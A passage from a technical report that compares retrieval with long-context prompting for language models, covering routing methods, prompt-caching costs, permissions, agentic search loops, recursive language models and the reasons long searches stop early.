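Weller and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, built a data set called LIMIT to show the effect in practice. Each document is a short list of things a person likes, and each query asks who likes one particular thing. Each query has two correct documents, and the queries together require many different pairs. The researchers tested leading embedding models with vectors of 1,024 to 4,096 entries on 50,000 of these documents, and the models struggled to reach 20 percent recall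 even in their top 100 results. The models also fell short of full recall on a version with only 46 documents.

Training a model on similar data did not significantly help, which suggests that unfamiliar wording was not the problem. LIMIT is a stress test with an unusually dense set of pairs, so it does not show how often ordinary questions run into the limit. A keyword index largely avoids the limit because it amounts to a vector with one entry for every word in the vocabulary.

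A reranker can also avoid much of the problem, because it reads the question and a passage together instead of compressing each into one vector. Banerjee and colleagues used a version of NoLiMa, the needle test whose questions share almost no words with the answers, and measured the fewest passages needed to cover the evidence for every question. In a million characters of text, two-step questions required 920 of 5,671 passages with vector search and 1,061 with BM25. With a reranker the number fell to 149, about a tenth as much text as vector search needed. When the evidence was in a single passage, the reranker ranked it first at every length they tried. The bottleneck in their title is therefore partly a limit of one-step vector search, and their main comparisons did not include a reranker.

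### Choosing an approach for each question

Since most questions get the same answer either way, a system can try retrieval first and read everything only when it has to. Li and colleagues proposed a method called Self-Route that does this. The model receives the retrieved chunks and an instruction to write "unanswerable" if they do not contain the answer. If it writes an answer, the system accepts it; otherwise, the system asks again with the full text in the prompt.

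With Gemini 1.5 Pro, Self-Route scored 46.4 on the nine sets, between 37.3 for RAG and 49.7 for the full text, and used 38 percent of the tokens that full-context prompting did. With GPT-4o, it scored 48.9, about the same as the full text's 48.7, and used 61 percent of the tokens. GPT-4o declined to answer from the retrieved passages more often, so it used a larger share of the tokens but lost less accuracy.

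Self-Route fails when the model answers confidently from the wrong passage. Yeh and Li gave Gemma 3 27B a single lookalike passage for each trivia question it could not answer unaided, and it answered 25.1 percent of them incorrectly. Self-Route would have accepted all of those answers.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Route Before Retrieve*, make the choice before any search takes place. Their method, Pre-Route, gives a model the question, the document's title, type and length, its opening lines, the name of the model that will answer and the retrieval settings. The prompt takes the router through six steps:

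1. Identify the type of task and document.
2. Judge how the relevant information is likely to be spread.
3. Check that the document fits in the window.
4. Judge whether retrieval is likely to work.
5. Consider how capable the answering model is.
6. Weigh the likely gain against the extra tokens.

The router was judged by running both approaches on every question. Full text counts as the right choice only if it gives a better answer, and ties go to RAG because it is cheaper. The table shows results on LaRA, a set of questions about long documents, with answers graded from 0 to 4. Qwen3-235B both routed the questions and answered them.

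| Method | Answer score | Questions answered from the full text |
|---|---|---|
| Always full text | 3.46 | 100% |
| Always RAG | 3.32 | 0% |
| Self-Route | 3.39 | 41.1% |
| Pre-Route | 3.47 | 29.1% |

Pre-Route did as well as always reading the full text, though it used the full text for fewer than a third of the questions. It made the right choice 72 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for Self-Route. This is only modestly better than always picking RAG, which would have been right 66 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues also trained a much smaller router (1.7 billion weights) on the large models' reasoning, keeping only the examples that ended in the right choice. With Qwen3-8B as the answering model, the small router did as well as the large one.

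A third signal is the model's own uncertainty while it writes. Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, calculate the entropy of the model's predictions over the first 30 tokens of a RAG answer:

H = −(1/30) Σₜ Σ_w P(w) log P(w)

Here t runs over the 30 positions, w runs over all the tokens the model could write next, and P(w) is the probability of each. If the model is certain of every token, H is zero. With natural logarithms, a choice between two equally likely tokens gives 0.69, and a choice among about three gives 1.2, the chosen threshold. If H is above the threshold, the system discards the partial answer and starts again with the full text. A small classifier identifies questions about a whole document, which the system answers from the full text without trying retrieval.

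In 2,000 RAG answers about financial filings, the rate of made-up content had a correlation of 0.85 with entropy. When entropy was below 0.6, the text supported 94 percent of the answers, and when it was above 1.8, 72 percent contained unsupported claims. On parts of LongBench v2, the router scored 56.9 percent, compared with 41.2 percent for RAG alone and 58.4 percent for the full text, and it used the full text for only 18.2 percent of all queries.

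These numbers should be read with caution. If the router passed 18.2 percent of the LongBench v2 questions to the full-text model and gained 15.7 points, at least 86 percent of those answers must have gone from wrong to right, although the full-text model was right on only 58.4 percent overall. The share passed on may have been higher on that benchmark than on average. The gap between RAG and full text also mixes two effects, because Llama 4 Maverick wrote the RAG answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro read the full text. The method also requires the model's token probabilities, which not every provider supplies.

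### Which models and questions favour each approach

Differences in model strength explain much of the disagreement between studies. Chen and colleagues compared reading everything with retrieving first on LaRA, using Qwen3 models of five sizes, and the better approach changed between 8 and 30 billion parameters.

| Qwen3 model | Always full text | Always RAG |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 2.13 | 2.70 |
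| 4B | 2.89 | 3.08 |
| 8B | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| 30B | 3.37 | 3.18 |
| 235B | 3.46 | 3.32 |

These are scores without written reasoning. With reasoning, the 8B model did equally well whether it read everything or retrieved first. Small models lose more accuracy in long prompts, so they gain more from a retriever that shortens the prompt. A study that tests only small models will therefore tend to favour RAG.

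Which method scores higher on a benchmark can depend on the model. *GSM-Infinite* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 70B on 12 of LOFT's sets at 128,000 tokens. RAG with one search beat reading everything on ten sets, tied on one and lost on one. On a set that asks for the best counterargument to a claim, Llama scored 6 percent with everything in its prompt and 64 percent with RAG, but Gemini 1.5 Pro had scored 84 percent with everything in its prompt.

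Some types of question also favour reading the full text, provided it fits in the context window. Li and colleagues examined questions that the model had declared unanswerable from the retrieved chunks, and found four common causes. Some questions need several steps, such as the nationality of the performer of a certain song, where the retriever cannot search for the nationality until the performer is known. Others are too general to make a good query, such as what a group thinks about a topic, and some are too long and complex for the retriever. The fourth kind has an answer that the text only implies. In a story about a space voyage, for example, a reader can work out what caused the shadow behind the spaceship, but the passage that reveals the cause never mentions the shadow.

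Retrieval does best on questions with one explicit answer in one place, especially when the collection is too large for the window. It also helps when a wrong answer is worse than no answer, because a model given only a few passages is more likely to decline to answer. Neither retrieval nor reading everything suits questions about every item in a collection, such as the counts in Oolong. Models did badly on those even with the full text, and a retriever would pass on only a few of the messages. If the data is already in a database, an ordinary query does better than both, as LOFT's results showed.

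The newest leading models in these comparisons, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, scored far below GPT-6 Astra on picking one text from eight lookalikes. Stronger models have so far gained more from having the full text, so when a collection fits in the window, reading everything probably works better with current models, relative to retrieving first, than these results show.

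## What a long prompt costs and how it stays up to date

When a collection fits in the window, a strong model often answers best with all of it in the prompt. But processing all that text for every question is slow and expensive unless the provider stores the result for reuse.

### Why reading takes so much computation

When a model processes a prompt, dense attention compares each token with itself and every earlier token. For n tokens, that makes n(n + 1)/2 comparisons in each head of each layer, so the work is quadratic, meaning that it grows with the square of the prompt's length. A prompt of 1,000 tokens needs about 500,000 of these comparisons, and a prompt of a million tokens needs about 500 billion, a million times as many.

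A long prompt makes the user wait, because the model has to read all of it before writing the first word. Willison, a programmer who keeps notes on language models, reports a test from January 2025 on an Apple M2 Ultra computer. A model with seven billion weights took 350 seconds to read 120,000 tokens, then wrote its answer at 31 tokens a second.

Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the others. If that number stays the same as the prompt grows, the total work is linear, meaning proportional to the prompt's length. The step that selects the tokens has to be linear too, and Subquadratic contends that in some rival designs it is not. For its own model, Savant, the company reports 23 times fewer operations per attention layer than dense attention at 128,000 tokens, and 575 times fewer at 4 million. The reduction grows 25-fold while the prompt grows about 31-fold, probably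 because the count includes steps that are linear in both designs, such as computing the queries, keys and values.

By the company's measurements, Savant takes 10.28 seconds to return its first token at a million tokens and 45 seconds at 4 million. The wait is 4.4 times as long for four times the text. If it grew purely quadratically, it would be 16 times as long, or nearly three minutes. Still, 45 seconds is a long time to wait for a search result.

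### Prompt caching

If a user asks two questions about the same contracts, the model computes the same keys and values twice. Prompt caching avoids the repetition:

1. Mark the boundary. The program sends the documents first and the question last, with a marker called a breakpoint at the end of the documents.
2. Store. The model reads everything, and the provider keeps the keys and values of the tokens before the breakpoint. As OpenAI explains, the cache holds these numbers and not the tokens themselves. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, its system also keeps a hash, a short code computed from all the content up to the breakpoint.
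3. Match. With the next question, the program sends the whole prompt again. The provider computes the hash of the documents and compares it with the stored ones.
4. Continue. If the hashes match, the model starts from the stored keys and values and processes only the new question. Otherwise it reads everything again.

The reused part must be a prefix, an unbroken stretch that starts at the first token, because each token's key and value depend on everything before it. For the same reason, Anthropic does not offer caching for individual files. If a program puts the current time at the top of its prompt, its operator pays to store the documents with every question and never reuses them.

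Stored prompts expire. Anthropic keeps them for five minutes by default, or for an hour at a higher price, and each use restarts that period at no extra charge. The five minutes run from the start of a request, so if an answer takes four minutes to write, the next question must arrive within about a minute. On its recent models, OpenAI promises at least 30 minutes or, for a higher fee, 12 hours. This promise covers only the price, so a later request may still have to wait while the model reads the text again.

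Caching a long prompt lowers the price and the delay but doesn't change the answer, so a model that loses accuracy in long prompts loses just as much when they are cached.

### The cache as an index

In 2024 Brian Chan and colleagues proposed cache-augmented generation, in which a model processes a whole collection once, in advance, and stores the resulting keys and values. It then answers every question from this cache instead of retrieving documents through an index.

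A cache of keys and values is a very large index. In *Parallel Context-of-Experts Decoding for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Corallo and Papotti (2026) stored the keys and values of 1,222 short passages for Llama 3.1 8B, which took up 11.04 gigabytes. The passages average 74 tokens, so each token takes about 120 kilobytes, and a million tokens would need about 120 gigabytes. At four bytes of English text per token, the cache is some 30,000 times the size of the text.

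Corallo and Papotti keep a separate cache for each passage but still start with a search, which picks up to 90 passages for each question. The model runs once per passage, in parallel, with only that passage and the question in its prompt. It also runs once without a passage. At each step, every run scores the possible next tokens. The software raises a token's score if the passage made it more likely than it was without one, and lowers it if the search rated the passage a poor match. The highest-scoring token from any run becomes the next token in all of them, so the answer can take a name from one passage and a date from another.

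With the caches prepared, the first token arrived in 0.14 seconds, compared with 25.5 seconds when the model read the passages in one prompt. The total time fell much less, by a factor of about 1.7 for a 512-token answer to a 65,000-token prompt, because caching does not speed up writing the answer. The method also needs the model's internal scores, so it works only with models that users run themselves.

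### What 200 questions cost

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model at $8 per million input tokens, $10 per million tokens stored in the cache for five minutes, and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. Suppose a team asks 200 questions about a collection of a million tokens, ignoring the few tokens in the questions and answers. Without caching, the input costs 200 × $8, or $1,600. With caching, the team pays $10 for the first reading, which stores the collection, and $0.20 for each of the other 199, for a total of $49.80.

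In general, N questions about L million tokens cost

L × p × (w + (N − 1) × r)

where p is the ordinary input price, w is the multiplier for writing to the cache (1.25 here) and r is the multiplier for reading from it (0.025 here). Caching pays for itself at the second question, when the multipliers add up to 1.275 instead of 2.

If a retriever instead passes 5,000 tokens to the model for each question, the 200 questions use a million input tokens, which cost $8. The searches add $0.50 at OpenAI's price of $2.50 per 1,000 searches of a customer's files. The answers cost about $4 either way if each is 500 tokens long.

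The table repeats the calculation for the four current Claude models.

| Model | Whole collection, no caching | Whole collection, cached | 5,000 retrieved tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $1,600 | $49.80 | $8.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $800 | $44.80 | $4.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $400 | $22.40 | $2.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $100 | $10.58 | $0.10 |

Retrieval is cheapest on every model. The cached collection costs about six times as much as retrieval on Fable 5.2 and about 100 times as much on Haiku 5.5. The gap is larger on Haiku because its cache reads cost a tenth of its input price, compared with a fortieth on Fable, and because its prices are five times higher for prompts over 100,000 tokens, which affects only the long prompt.

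Retrieval also loses its price advantage if it sends the model too much text. On Fable 5.2, 25,000 fresh tokens cost $0.20, the same as reading a million from the cache. In the news-article experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, the best retrieval setting sent about 51,000 tokens. That would cost $0.41 per question, twice as much as a question about the whole cached collection.

These figures assume that the cache never expires between questions. If 200 questions arrive at random over an eight-hour day, the average gap is 2.4 minutes, but about one gap in eight is longer than five minutes, which is long enough for a five-minute cache to expire. The team would then pay the $10 storage charge about 26 times, for a total near $290. A one-hour cache costs $16 to write and would almost never expire, so the total would be $55.80. Neither cache saves money for a team that asks one question every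 two hours.

The price of cached prompts has fallen quickly. When Google introduced caching for Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, it halved the cost of a prompt and charged $4.50 per million tokens for each hour of storage, according to Willison's notes. At the long-prompt price then, the 200 questions would have cost about $700. They cost about $212 on Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in the current family, whose cache reads cost five times as much as Fable 5.2's.

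### Surcharges for long prompts

Some providers charge a higher rate per token once a prompt passes a certain length. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* lists the model's prices as $8 per million input tokens, $0.40 for cached input and $10 for writing to the cache for 30 minutes. If a request has more than 272,000 input tokens, the whole request is billed at double the input and cache prices and 1.5 times the output price. A prompt of 272,000 tokens costs $2.18, and one more token raises the cost to $4.35.

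GPT-6.2 Astra accepts at most 922,000 input tokens, so a fair comparison needs a slightly smaller collection. For 200 questions about 900,000 tokens, the cached input costs about $161 on GPT-6.2 Astra and $45 on Fable 5.2. The two models have the same basic input price, so the difference comes from the surcharge and Fable's cheaper cache reads.

Anthropic also had a surcharge in August 2025, when it charged double for Claude Sonnet 4's input on prompts over 200,000 tokens. It dropped the premium on its newer models in March 2026. Anthropic's *Pricing* says that a 900,000-token request costs the same per token as a 9,000-token one, though the later Haiku 5.5 is an exception.

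### When a document changes

When a document changes, a search index needs new entries only for that document, but a model with a cached prompt has to reprocess everything from the edit onwards.

Anthropic allows up to four breakpoints in a prompt, which limits how much text must be stored again after an edit. Suppose a million-token collection has one after every 250,000 tokens. If someone edits a document 600,000 tokens in, the first 500,000 tokens still match and cost $0.10 to read on Fable 5.2, while the other 500,000 cost $5 to store again. An edit on the first page costs the full $10. If edits fall evenly across the collection, storing text again costs an average of $6.25 per edit, so 20 edits a day, each followed by a question, would add about $125. Putting the documents that change most often at the end reduces this cost considerably.

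Another way is to leave the old text in place and add the new version at the end, as OpenAI advises for long conversations. The whole prefix then still matches. But the prompt contains two versions of the same document, which may contradict each other, and contradictory passages caused most of the harm in Liu's tests of small models. This method also can't remove a document, so a client's file that the firm has to delete stays in until someone rebuilds the prompt.

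A provider's cache never supplies old text, unlike an index that hasn't been updated. The program sends the full text every time and the cache reuses only exact matches, so if a file has changed, the model reads the new version. A home-built store like that of Corallo and Papotti can become outdated as an index does, because it keeps the processed passages in place of the originals. They recommend it for collections that seldom change.

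### Collections larger than any window

With a cached prompt, the cost of each question grows with the size of the collection. On Fable 5.2, each question about a collection of 10 million tokens would take ten prompts and cost $2, plus another step to combine the ten answers. With retrieval, the cost stays at about $0.04 because the model still receives 5,000 tokens.

Reading the 125 billion tokens in AkitaOnRails's example once would cost a million dollars at Fable 5.2's input price. Savant would need about 31,000 full windows to read them all, which would take 16 days at 45 seconds per window if it read them one after another. OpenAI's file search stores a customer's files for $0.10 per gigabyte per day, or about $50 a day for the 500 gigabytes in that example.

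Products built around long prompts also reach this limit. In November 2024 Steven Johnson, who works on NotebookLM, said that "various other tricks" let NotebookLM effectively handle 25 million words, far more than fit in its context window.

### Who may read which documents

In most organizations, people have access to different files. A search system can store a list of permitted readers with each index entry and remove forbidden documents from a user's results before showing them. A long prompt has no such filter. The model can draw on anything in the prompt to answer any question, so an employee who asks about pay could receive an answer based on a colleague's contract. An instruction to keep the contract secret works only if the model follows it every time. The safe approach is to include in each person's prompt only documents that person is allowed to read.

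That means a different prompt for each set of permissions, and these prompts can share a cache only up to the point where their text first differs. A firm might have 20 departments, each allowed to read 800,000 tokens of common documents and 200,000 of its own. If the common documents come first in every prompt, caching everything on Fable 5.2 costs $8 once plus $2 for each department, or $48 in total, compared with $200 for 20 separate million-token caches. The saving depends on permissions being nested. If one employee may read files A and B, another B and C, and a third A and C, no ordering lets all three prompts begin with the same file.

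Shared caches can also leak information. A cached prompt costs less, so someone could submit a guess at a confidential text and learn from the lower price that another person had already sent it. OpenAI suggests that developers give each customer a separate cache key to prevent this. Anthropic never shares caches between organizations, and on its own service it also keeps caches separate between workspaces in the same organization.

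## Models that run their own searches

The RAG systems compared earlier in this report search once, before the model starts to write, so a model that receives the wrong passages cannot retrieve others. In agentic search, the model issues the queries, reads the results and searches again until it has an answer. The collection stays outside the prompt, and the context window serves as working space.

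### One question over the web

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about who was governor of a certain state in 2005, without naming the state or its country. The state shares its state bird with another state, has the lowest population density in the country and has a border of more than 800 kilometres with one neighbour. The answer is Shilendra Kumar Singh, then governor of Arunachal Pradesh in north-east India.

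Their software gives the model three tools: one searches the web, one opens a page and one submits the answer. A successful run could go like this:

1. Plan. The model reads the question and writes a short piece of reasoning, followed by a query such as "least densely populated state".
2. Search. The software runs the query and adds the top ten results to the prompt, each with a title, an address and a brief description.
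3. Compare. The results mention Alaska and Arunachal Pradesh. Alaska borders no other US state, so the model drops it.
4. Open. The model asks for the page on Arunachal Pradesh and states what it needs from it. A smaller model reads the page and returns the relevant parts: the state bird is the hornbill, and the border with Assam is just over 800 kilometres long.
5. Search again. The model searches for the governors of Arunachal Pradesh, a query it could not have written at the start.
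6. Finish. The model submits the name.

Researchers call this loop ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. It can handle the multi-step questions that defeat a single retrieval.

The software sends the whole history back to the model at every step, so the prompt keeps growing. Suppose each step adds 4,000 tokens. After 50 steps the prompt holds 200,000 tokens, but the model has processed 4,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 5.1 million, over the whole run. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists the model, a cheaper relative of GPT-6 Astra, at $2 per million input tokens and $0.10 per million cached ones. At those prices, the input would cost $10.20 without caching and $0.89 with it ($0.40 for the 200,000 new tokens and $0.49 for the 4.9 million repeated ones), if there is no extra charge for storing tokens in the cache.

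### The same question over a folder of files

The loop also works on a folder of text files, such as 10,000 saved encyclopedia articles. The simplest search tool lists every line containing an exact string of characters. It needs no index, chunks or embeddings, and it always searches the current version of each file.

The model might first search for "lowest population density". This misses an article that describes the state as the most sparsely populated, so the model tries that wording next. A search for "hornbill" brings up the articles on Arunachal Pradesh and Kerala, which share the bird. For the last step, a search for "2005" could fail even in the right file if the list gives Singh's term as 2004 to 2007, so the model has to open the list and read it.

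An empty result from this kind of search proves only that the string is absent, since the files may still contain the answer in other words. A single keyword search has the same weakness, but a model in a loop can try several wordings before it reports that the answer isn't there.

### What happens when the window fills

Long tasks can fill even GPT-4.1's window of 1,047,576 tokens, according to *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's notes on making such a system. The software must then either stop or make room, usually by compaction, which replaces most of the history with a summary.

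In OpenAI's service for developers, compaction starts when the prompt exceeds a length the developer sets. OpenAI's published example response keeps the user's message word for word and replaces the rest with a single encrypted item. The developer therefore cannot read the summary to check which details it kept.

A summary keeps what seemed important when the model wrote it. In the governor question, it might record that the model had ruled out Alaska but omit the reason, or keep a fact but omit the address of the page it came from. OpenAI gives examples from programming, such as a summary that leaves out why an attempted fix failed. Repeated compaction makes this worse because each new summary is partly a summary of the previous one.

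GPT-6 Astra came with a different method of managing context in Codex, OpenAI's tool for programming and other long tasks. The model keeps notes across context windows and can search earlier windows for a requirement or test result missing from the notes. According to the forum post *Experimental Context Management / Compaction in Codex*, Codex also keeps the active text within a token budget and can open a new window when needed. At first, users had to switch the feature on, and OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks.

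The agent's own history becomes another collection to search. The model can recover a lost detail only if it notices that something is missing and searches for the right words. OpenAI's announcement includes no comparison of scores with and without the feature.

OpenAI has also changed the default size of the window, which affects how soon it fills. It had cut the default in Codex from 372,000 to 272,000 tokens. *OpenAI shrank the Codex context window on purpose* defends the cut on the grounds that large windows cost more, respond more slowly and lose quality well before the limit. In October 2026 the company raised the default for GPT-6.1 Sol from 272,000 to 500,000 tokens. The Chinese technology news outlet IT之家 reports in *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.1 Sol默认上下文长度从272k提升至500k* (2026) that OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux expected far fewer compactions and called the new size the best balance for most users.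 Users can still set the window as high as a million tokens.

### Recursive language models

Compaction assumes that the model can safely forget some of what it has read. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, avoid this by never putting the long text in the window at all. Their design works as follows:

1. Load. The software stores the user's prompt as a variable in a Python session. It tells the model only how long the text is, how it begins and how to reach the rest.
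2. Probe. The model writes code that prints a sample or searches for a word, and the software shows it a shortened version of the output.
3. Divide. The model writes code that cuts the text into pieces and sends each one to a language model with a question. The replies go into variables, not into the window.
4. Combine. More code counts, sorts or merges the replies, or sends them to a model for a summary.
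5. Return. When the code fills a variable named Final, the software returns its contents as the answer.

If each round adds 2,000 tokens, a window of 272,000 tokens allows 136 rounds, and each round can start thousands of calls. For example, to find the most common category in an Oolong prompt, the model can write a loop that calls a smaller model to label every item, then count the labels with ordinary code.

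Zhang and colleagues compared this design with other methods on four tasks, using GPT-5 throughout. One task is a set of multiple-choice questions about computer code. BrowseComp-Plus has hard research questions to be answered from a fixed set of documents, and here each question came with 1,000 of them. Oolong-Pairs is a variant of Oolong whose answers depend on pairs of items, so 500 items would give about 125,000 pairs. The table shows scores out of 100 and prompt lengths in tokens.

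| Method | Code, 23K–4.2M | BrowseComp-Plus, 6M–11M | Oolong, 131K | Oolong-Pairs, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent with keyword search | 22.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| Agent with compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, text in the prompt | 18.0 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 3.1 |
| OpenCode, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive, no calls to other models | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
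| Recursive, one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive, up to three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

OpenCode is an ordinary open-source programming agent. On BrowseComp-Plus it scored zero with the documents in its prompt, where they did not fit, and 94 with them in a file. The second score was slightly higher than that of any recursive version. Most of the gain on that task therefore came from moving the text out of the context window, and calls to other models raised the recursive design's score only from 88 to 92. Apart from the needed documents, the collection was selected at random, which makes it easier to search than one with many similar documents.

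Recursion made a large difference on Oolong-Pairs, where GPT-5 alone scored almost nothing even though the text fitted easily in its window. That set has only 20 questions, but the gap is too wide to be chance. The Oolong set has 50, so the four-point difference between OpenCode and one level of recursion is two questions. The comparison with compaction is a little unfair, because a much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, wrote the summaries.

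One level of recursion cost $0.99 per BrowseComp-Plus question on average. Having GPT-5-mini read all the documents once would have cost between $1.50 and $2.75. Costs varied widely, and a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer raised the averages. The open-weight model Qwen3-Coder started thousands of calls for basic tasks until the researchers added a warning to its instructions. It also made more coding errors than GPT-5, and its Oolong score fell from 48 to 26 when the researchers allowed a second level of calls.

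A later paper, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), describes the idea as a stack of frames. When the model opens a subproblem, it reads only that subproblem's frame and passes only the answer back to the frame below.

### StateLM

In *The Pensieve Paradigm*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to delete text from their own context windows. These models, called StateLM, have tools to measure a text, build a keyword index, search it, read one chunk, write notes and delete earlier messages from the prompt. They usually search, read a chunk, note the useful facts and delete the chunk, so the prompt repeatedly grows and shrinks.

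The researchers started from Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. They collected 3,374 runs in which Claude Opus 4.1 used the same tools, and kept the 2,264 that reached the right answer and deleted old text in time. They trained the models on these runs, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and gave the largest penalty to runs that never finished or had the wrong format.

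They then ran a needle test with 60 questions at each of eight text lengths. They removed the search tool, because with it StateLM would have found the needle almost every time at any length. The models had to read the text chunk by chunk. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | 32K tokens | 128K | 256K | 512K | 1M | 2M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, all three sizes | 100 | 88.3 | 41.7 | 23.3 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
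| StateLM-4B | 95.0 | 95.6 | 88.3 | 76.7 | 53.9 | 32.2 |
| StateLM-8B | 99.4 | 98.3 | 99.4 | 95.6 | 88.9 | 67.2 |
| StateLM-14B | 100 | 99.4 | 97.8 | 89.5 | 95.0 | 83.9 |

The ordinary Qwen3 models received only the first 128,000 tokens, so at 512,000 tokens about three quarters of the needles were not in their prompts. Their collapse shows only that text outside the window is lost. StateLM's decline is more informative. StateLM reads everything in pieces, which depends on noting the right fact when it reaches it, and its smallest model missed two thirds of the needles at 2 million tokens.

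On BrowseComp-Plus, with the search tool restored, the best StateLM scored 52.7 percent and the ordinary Qwen3-14B scored 5.5 percent. The training mattered most for small models. Without this training, Qwen3-14B correctly answered at most 30 percent of questions about long books, even with the same tools and detailed instructions. It often failed because it overfilled its window. But the much larger Qwen3-235B scored 55.3 percent on BrowseComp-Plus with the same tools and no special training.

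Many of StateLM's remaining errors came from its keyword search, which missed evidence worded differently from the question. Each deleted message also leaves a short marker, and over a long run these markers fill the window.

### Why long searches end too early

Xia and colleagues studied what goes wrong when a model's context window is never cleared. They tested four open models, GLM-4.7, GLM-5.0, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5, whose windows hold 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. The questions came from three benchmarks: BrowseComp, which requires long searches of the live web; xbench-DeepSearch, another web test; and BrowseComp-Plus. Each run had at most 100 turns. A judging model sorted the results by whether the tested model gave up, answered with stated doubts, answered confidently, or ran out of context or turns. Its labels matched those of human judges on 98.7 percent of 300 runs.

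Many runs ended far short of the limit. On BrowseComp, Qwen3.5 gave up on 20 percent of its runs, gave a wrong answer with stated doubts on 34 percent, and gave a confident wrong answer on 12 percent. In the printed run on the governor question, the model assumed that the country was the United States. It reasoned that Alaska shares neither its state bird nor a border with another US state, and it dismissed a search result about Lapland because Lapland is not a US state. It then suggested that the question might contain errors and named Frank Murkowski, the governor of Alaska in 2005.

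Longer runs failed more often, but difficult questions also take longer, so length alone may not be the cause. Even on questions that a model answered correctly in at least four out of five attempts, giving up and doubtful wrong answers were common among the failed attempts. Among runs of similar length, these two failures were more common when more of the steps had led nowhere. Telling the model to keep searching barely helped. On BrowseComp, GLM-4.7's rate of these failures went from 58.2 to 57.8 percent.

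Removing old text from the prompt worked better. The table shows what happened to Qwen3.5 on BrowseComp, as percentages of runs.

| Method | Correct | Gave up, or wrong with doubts | No answer | Tool calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 35.0 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 21.7 |
| Summarize at 32,000 tokens | 46.6 | 2.4 | 38.0 | 57.7 |
| Discard all but the last tool result | 44.6 | 19.4 | 17.0 | 40.8 |
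| Keep only the last three turns in full | 43.8 | 33.8 | 4.2 | 40.5 |
| Last three turns plus a summary | 48.2 | 16.2 | 17.6 | 46.8 |
| Sub-agents that return only results | 54.0 | 6.4 | 30.4 | 57.4 |

Triggering a summary after ten turns, or when the search seemed stuck, gave almost the same accuracy as triggering one at 32,000 tokens. With sub-agents, the two failures fell by 47 points, but correct answers rose by only 19 points. Most of the remaining 28 points were runs that hit the 100-turn limit instead, with more than twice as many tool calls.

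The best remedy depended on the model. Averaged over the three tests, sub-agents raised Qwen3.5's score from 54.4 to 64.9 percent, the largest gain of any method. Sub-agents helped GLM-4.7 less than summaries or trimming did. Summarizing at a set length helped it most, raising its score from 51.8 to 60.4 percent.

Another remedy, which leaves the prompt unchanged, is to run each question eight times, discard the runs that give up or express doubt, and take the most common answer among the rest. This beat voting over all eight runs by 4.5 points for Qwen3.5 and 2.6 for GLM-4.7. However, doubt is not always a good reason to discard an answer. Only 6 percent of Qwen3.5's doubtful answers were right on BrowseComp, but two thirds were right on BrowseComp-Plus.

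These models are weaker searchers than the current leaders, such as GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI reports 91.5 percent on BrowseComp. Xia and colleagues left out closed models because their reasoning is usually encrypted, so it is unclear how often the leading models stop too early.

### Whether adding search shows that the window is too small

GPT-6 Astra can accept a million tokens and almost always picks the right text from eight lookalikes, yet OpenAI still gave it a way to search its earlier windows. Critics of long windows can reasonably cite this as evidence that a window is not enough. The web will not fit in a window, and an agent's history keeps growing as it works. But the feature searches text that has already left the prompt, so it is not evidence that lookup fails on text still in the prompt.

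Defenders of long windows reply that a longer window improves each search step, because the model can open whole files instead of fragments and compacts its history less often. OpenAI cited less frequent compaction as a reason for its October change. Liu and colleagues also offer some support. They ran StateLM with a 32,000-token window on most tests but allowed it 128,000 tokens on BrowseComp-Plus because it performed better there with the larger window.

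The results of Xia and colleagues limit that reply, since all four of their models still had unused context when they stopped searching. Even so, a smaller working window was not clearly better. When Qwen3.5 summarized its history at 32,000 tokens instead of 64,000, it gave up or answered with doubts much less often, but its accuracy on BrowseComp was 46.6 percent compared with 45.0, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

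When the text fits in the context window, how a model searches may matter more than whether it searches. On Oolong, GPT-5 did better when it could send every item to another model than when it read the whole prompt at once. In the earlier test by Bertsch and colleagues, GPT-5 did worse when it could run keyword searches over the transcripts than when it read them whole. A keyword search skips every line that lacks the chosen word, but a question about the whole text depends on those lines too.

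## How an answer is tied to its sources

Few people will check an answer by reading the thousand pages they pasted into a prompt or the dozens of web pages an agent opened during a search. A citation lets them check one passage instead. But attention carries content forward without a file name or page number, so the model or the software around it has to supply the reference separately.

### What a citation can point to

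A passage in the prompt is fixed, so if an answer quotes a lease, a program can search the lease for the quoted words without anyone judging the result. Imran and Solanky (2026), in *ResearchQA*, ran this check on eight models that answered questions about research papers. Software that extracts text from a PDF often leaves hyphens at line breaks and stray spaces inside words, so even an accurate quotation can fail an exact match. Their program cleans both texts the same way and, if they still differ, compares them with all the spaces removed. They decided against comparing embeddings because an invented quotation on the paper's subject would pass.

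Between 70.0 and 84.5 percent of the models' quotations matched. Some of the failures are probably due to leftover noise. GPT-5.4 scored 83.4 percent on these papers, but *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported a score of 97.4 percent for its quotations from medical guidelines stored as plain text.

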